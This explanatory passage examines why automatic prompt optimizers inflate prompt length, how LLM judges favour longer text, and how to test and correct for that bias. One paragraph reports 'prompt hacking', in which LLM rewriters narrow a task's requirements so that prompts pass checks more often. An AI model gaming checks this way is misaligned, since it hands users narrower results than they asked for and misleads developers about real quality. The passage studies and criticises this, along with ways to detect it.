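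On the instruction-following tasks, the researchers selected the first prompt that passed in all 20 of its trial runs. If no prompt did, they selected the one with the highest pass rate. They also selected TextGrad's prompts by pass rate. In a variant called PrefPO-Minimal, they instructed the rewriter to make as few changes as possible.

| Optimizer | Average length relative to the original | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
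|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

TextGrad's prompts grew 14.7 times in length on average, and some grew much more, although Singhal and colleagues describe the growth as "up to" 14.7 times. The lengths include those of prompts that were produced during the search but not selected.

A likely explanation is that rewriters add rules after failures but have no reason to delete old ones when prompts are scored by pass rate. Searches that score prompts by accuracy also tend to lengthen them. GEPA, for example, turned a 55-character chess instruction into prompts of several thousand characters.

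On one of the tasks, the extra text made no difference to the pass rate. The target model had to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop and end it with a set phrase. TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long. It banned apostrophes and accented letters and included a long checklist for verifying the last line character by character. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and PrefPO-Minimal's had 302. The model's poems passed every time with all three prompts.

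Some of the extra rules make a task easier to pass by narrowing it, which Singhal and colleagues call *prompt hacking*. For example, a task asks for a newspaper advertisement of fewer than 200 words in which "unfortunately" appears three to five times. A rewrite that demands at most 150 words and exactly three uses will probably pass more often, but it rules out many advertisements that the user would have accepted. Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each prompt for prompt hacking three times and took the majority verdict. It flagged 31% of PrefPO-Minimal's prompts, a somewhat smaller share than PrefPO's and a far smaller share than TextGrad's. It also flagged an original prompt that merely included an instruction to answer in English, so some of the other flags are probably mistaken too.

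Longer prompts did not clearly improve accuracy on nine reasoning and language tasks. TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters and averaged 85.0% accuracy, while PrefPO's stayed short and averaged 87.5%. MIPROv2 averaged 87.3% with prompts in which up to a third of the text was repetitive. Much of that repetition may come from worked examples, which share a format and are not necessarily padding.

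### When the extra text is useful

A longer prompt can contain information that the target model can't get any other way. If the shop told its rewriter that three-star reviews count as negative, adding that sentence to the prompt would probably improve accuracy more than any rewording, and a judge would be right to score the longer prompt higher.

Fazelnia and colleagues report mixed results on prompt length from Spotify's system for describing listeners' tastes. The longest version of the prompt scored highest for factuality and coherence, but a shorter one scored highest for specificity. They then shortened a prompt with LLMLingua, a tool that removes the words it estimates to be least informative.

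| Prompt | Tokens | Factuality (1 to 10) | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 6,800 | 8.66 | 100% |
| Compressed to a half | 3,428 | 8.61 | 100% |
| Compressed to a quarter | 1,803 | 7.80 | 73.1% |
| Compressed to an eighth | 1,202 | 3.31 | 16.5% |

About half of the text was unnecessary for factuality and output validity, but further cuts did serious damage. A language model judge scored factuality, so those scores could also be biased, but a program can check validity. An optimizer also produced a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third of the length of the best handwritten one, with an average quality score of 80.2%. A prompt's content evidently matters more than its length. This is also consistent with Gong and Wen's finding that extraneous material was associated with lower scores on some tasks.

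### A test with padded prompts

One can test whether a judge favours useful content or mere length by comparing three prompts: the original, a useful rewrite, and a padded version that is as long as the rewrite but adds no information. The judge scores all three, and the target model runs with each on the same labelled examples. The shop's results might look like this, with all numbers invented except the word counts.

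| Prompt | Words | Judge's score (1 to 5) | Correct out of 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Label this review as positive or negative." | 7 | 2.5 | 160 |
| Useful rewrite: "Answer 'positive' if the writer is satisfied without serious reservations, and otherwise 'negative'." | 13 | 4.0 | 166 |
| Padded: "Please read this review and then label this review as positive or negative." | 13 | 3.5 | 160 |

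The judge scores the useful rewrite 1.5 points above the original. It scores the padded version 1.0 point above the original, even though the padding doesn't improve accuracy, so about two-thirds of its preference for the useful rewrite could be due to length. An unbiased judge would give the padded version about the same score as the original, or a lower one. The padded version also needs an accuracy test, because a gain in accuracy would mean the added words were useful, at least for this target model.

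A real test would need many such sets of prompts from different tasks, and much longer padding. It would also need a useful rewrite whose gain is well established, because six more correct answers out of 200 could easily be chance.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that making a text longer can also change its fluency and style. The survey describes a separate bias towards specific details such as numbers, technical terms and citations of authorities. The padding should therefore avoid such details and have the same layout as the useful rewrite. If several people or models write the padding, one writer's style is less likely to determine the result.

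### Reducing the advantage of length

One remedy is a *concision criterion*, which deducts points for unnecessary text. The hygiene rubric has one, and it gave long prompts low scores. But a judge that reads only the prompt may be unable to identify which text is necessary. Without the labels, it could mark the sentence about three-star reviews as needless. The criterion can also favour prompts that are too short. GPT-4.1 gave the original prompts the highest hygiene ratings, although the target model failed with them more than half the time.

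A developer can instead ask the rewriter to add less. PrefPO-Minimal's prompts were less than half as long as PrefPO's, but the share of tasks on which they passed all 20 runs was 6.7 percentage points lower. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller or larger. Giving the judge more detailed instructions is not a reliable remedy either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the share of judges' errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points with such instructions, but overall accuracy rarely changed.

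*Length adjustment* corrects the scores afterwards. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) applies two versions to AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. One version keeps only the questions on which the two answers differ in length by at most 25%. The other fits a logistic curve to the judge's choices. In its simplest form this is

P(win) = 1/(1 + e^−(α + βΔ)),

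where Δ is the difference in length and α and β are estimated from the data. Setting Δ to zero gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length.

The two ways of adjusting for length can disagree. With Claude Haiku as the judge, Google's Flash-Lite model beat its Flash model on answers of similar length, but Flash won under the logistic adjustment. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were 43% shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and which of the two ranked higher after adjustment depended on the judge and the method. Adjustment can also remove a real advantage. If nearly all the useful rewrites are long, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of their higher score is due to length.

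In *paired comparison*, the judge chooses between two texts, so it doesn't have to score them consistently on a scale. But the padded-answer experiments used paired comparisons and still found verbosity bias. Soumik tried several changes to the procedure, including showing each pair in both orders, and none reduced the bias for every judge.

Comparing outputs instead of prompts helps more, because a prompt then gets no credit for its own length. The outputs may still differ in length, and Singhal and colleagues told their judge "Don't index on length of reasoning too much". The shop avoids this problem if the target model returns only a label.

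With labelled examples, the shop can score prompts by their results instead of using a judge. It must still limit length separately, since searches based on accuracy also produce long prompts. It could delete one sentence at a time, rerun the prompt on the validation reviews and leave out any sentence whose removal makes no measurable difference. A small validation set would miss rules that matter only for rare reviews, so someone who knows the labelling rules should check each deletion. That person should also read the final prompt, because a rule may raise the measured score by narrowing the task.
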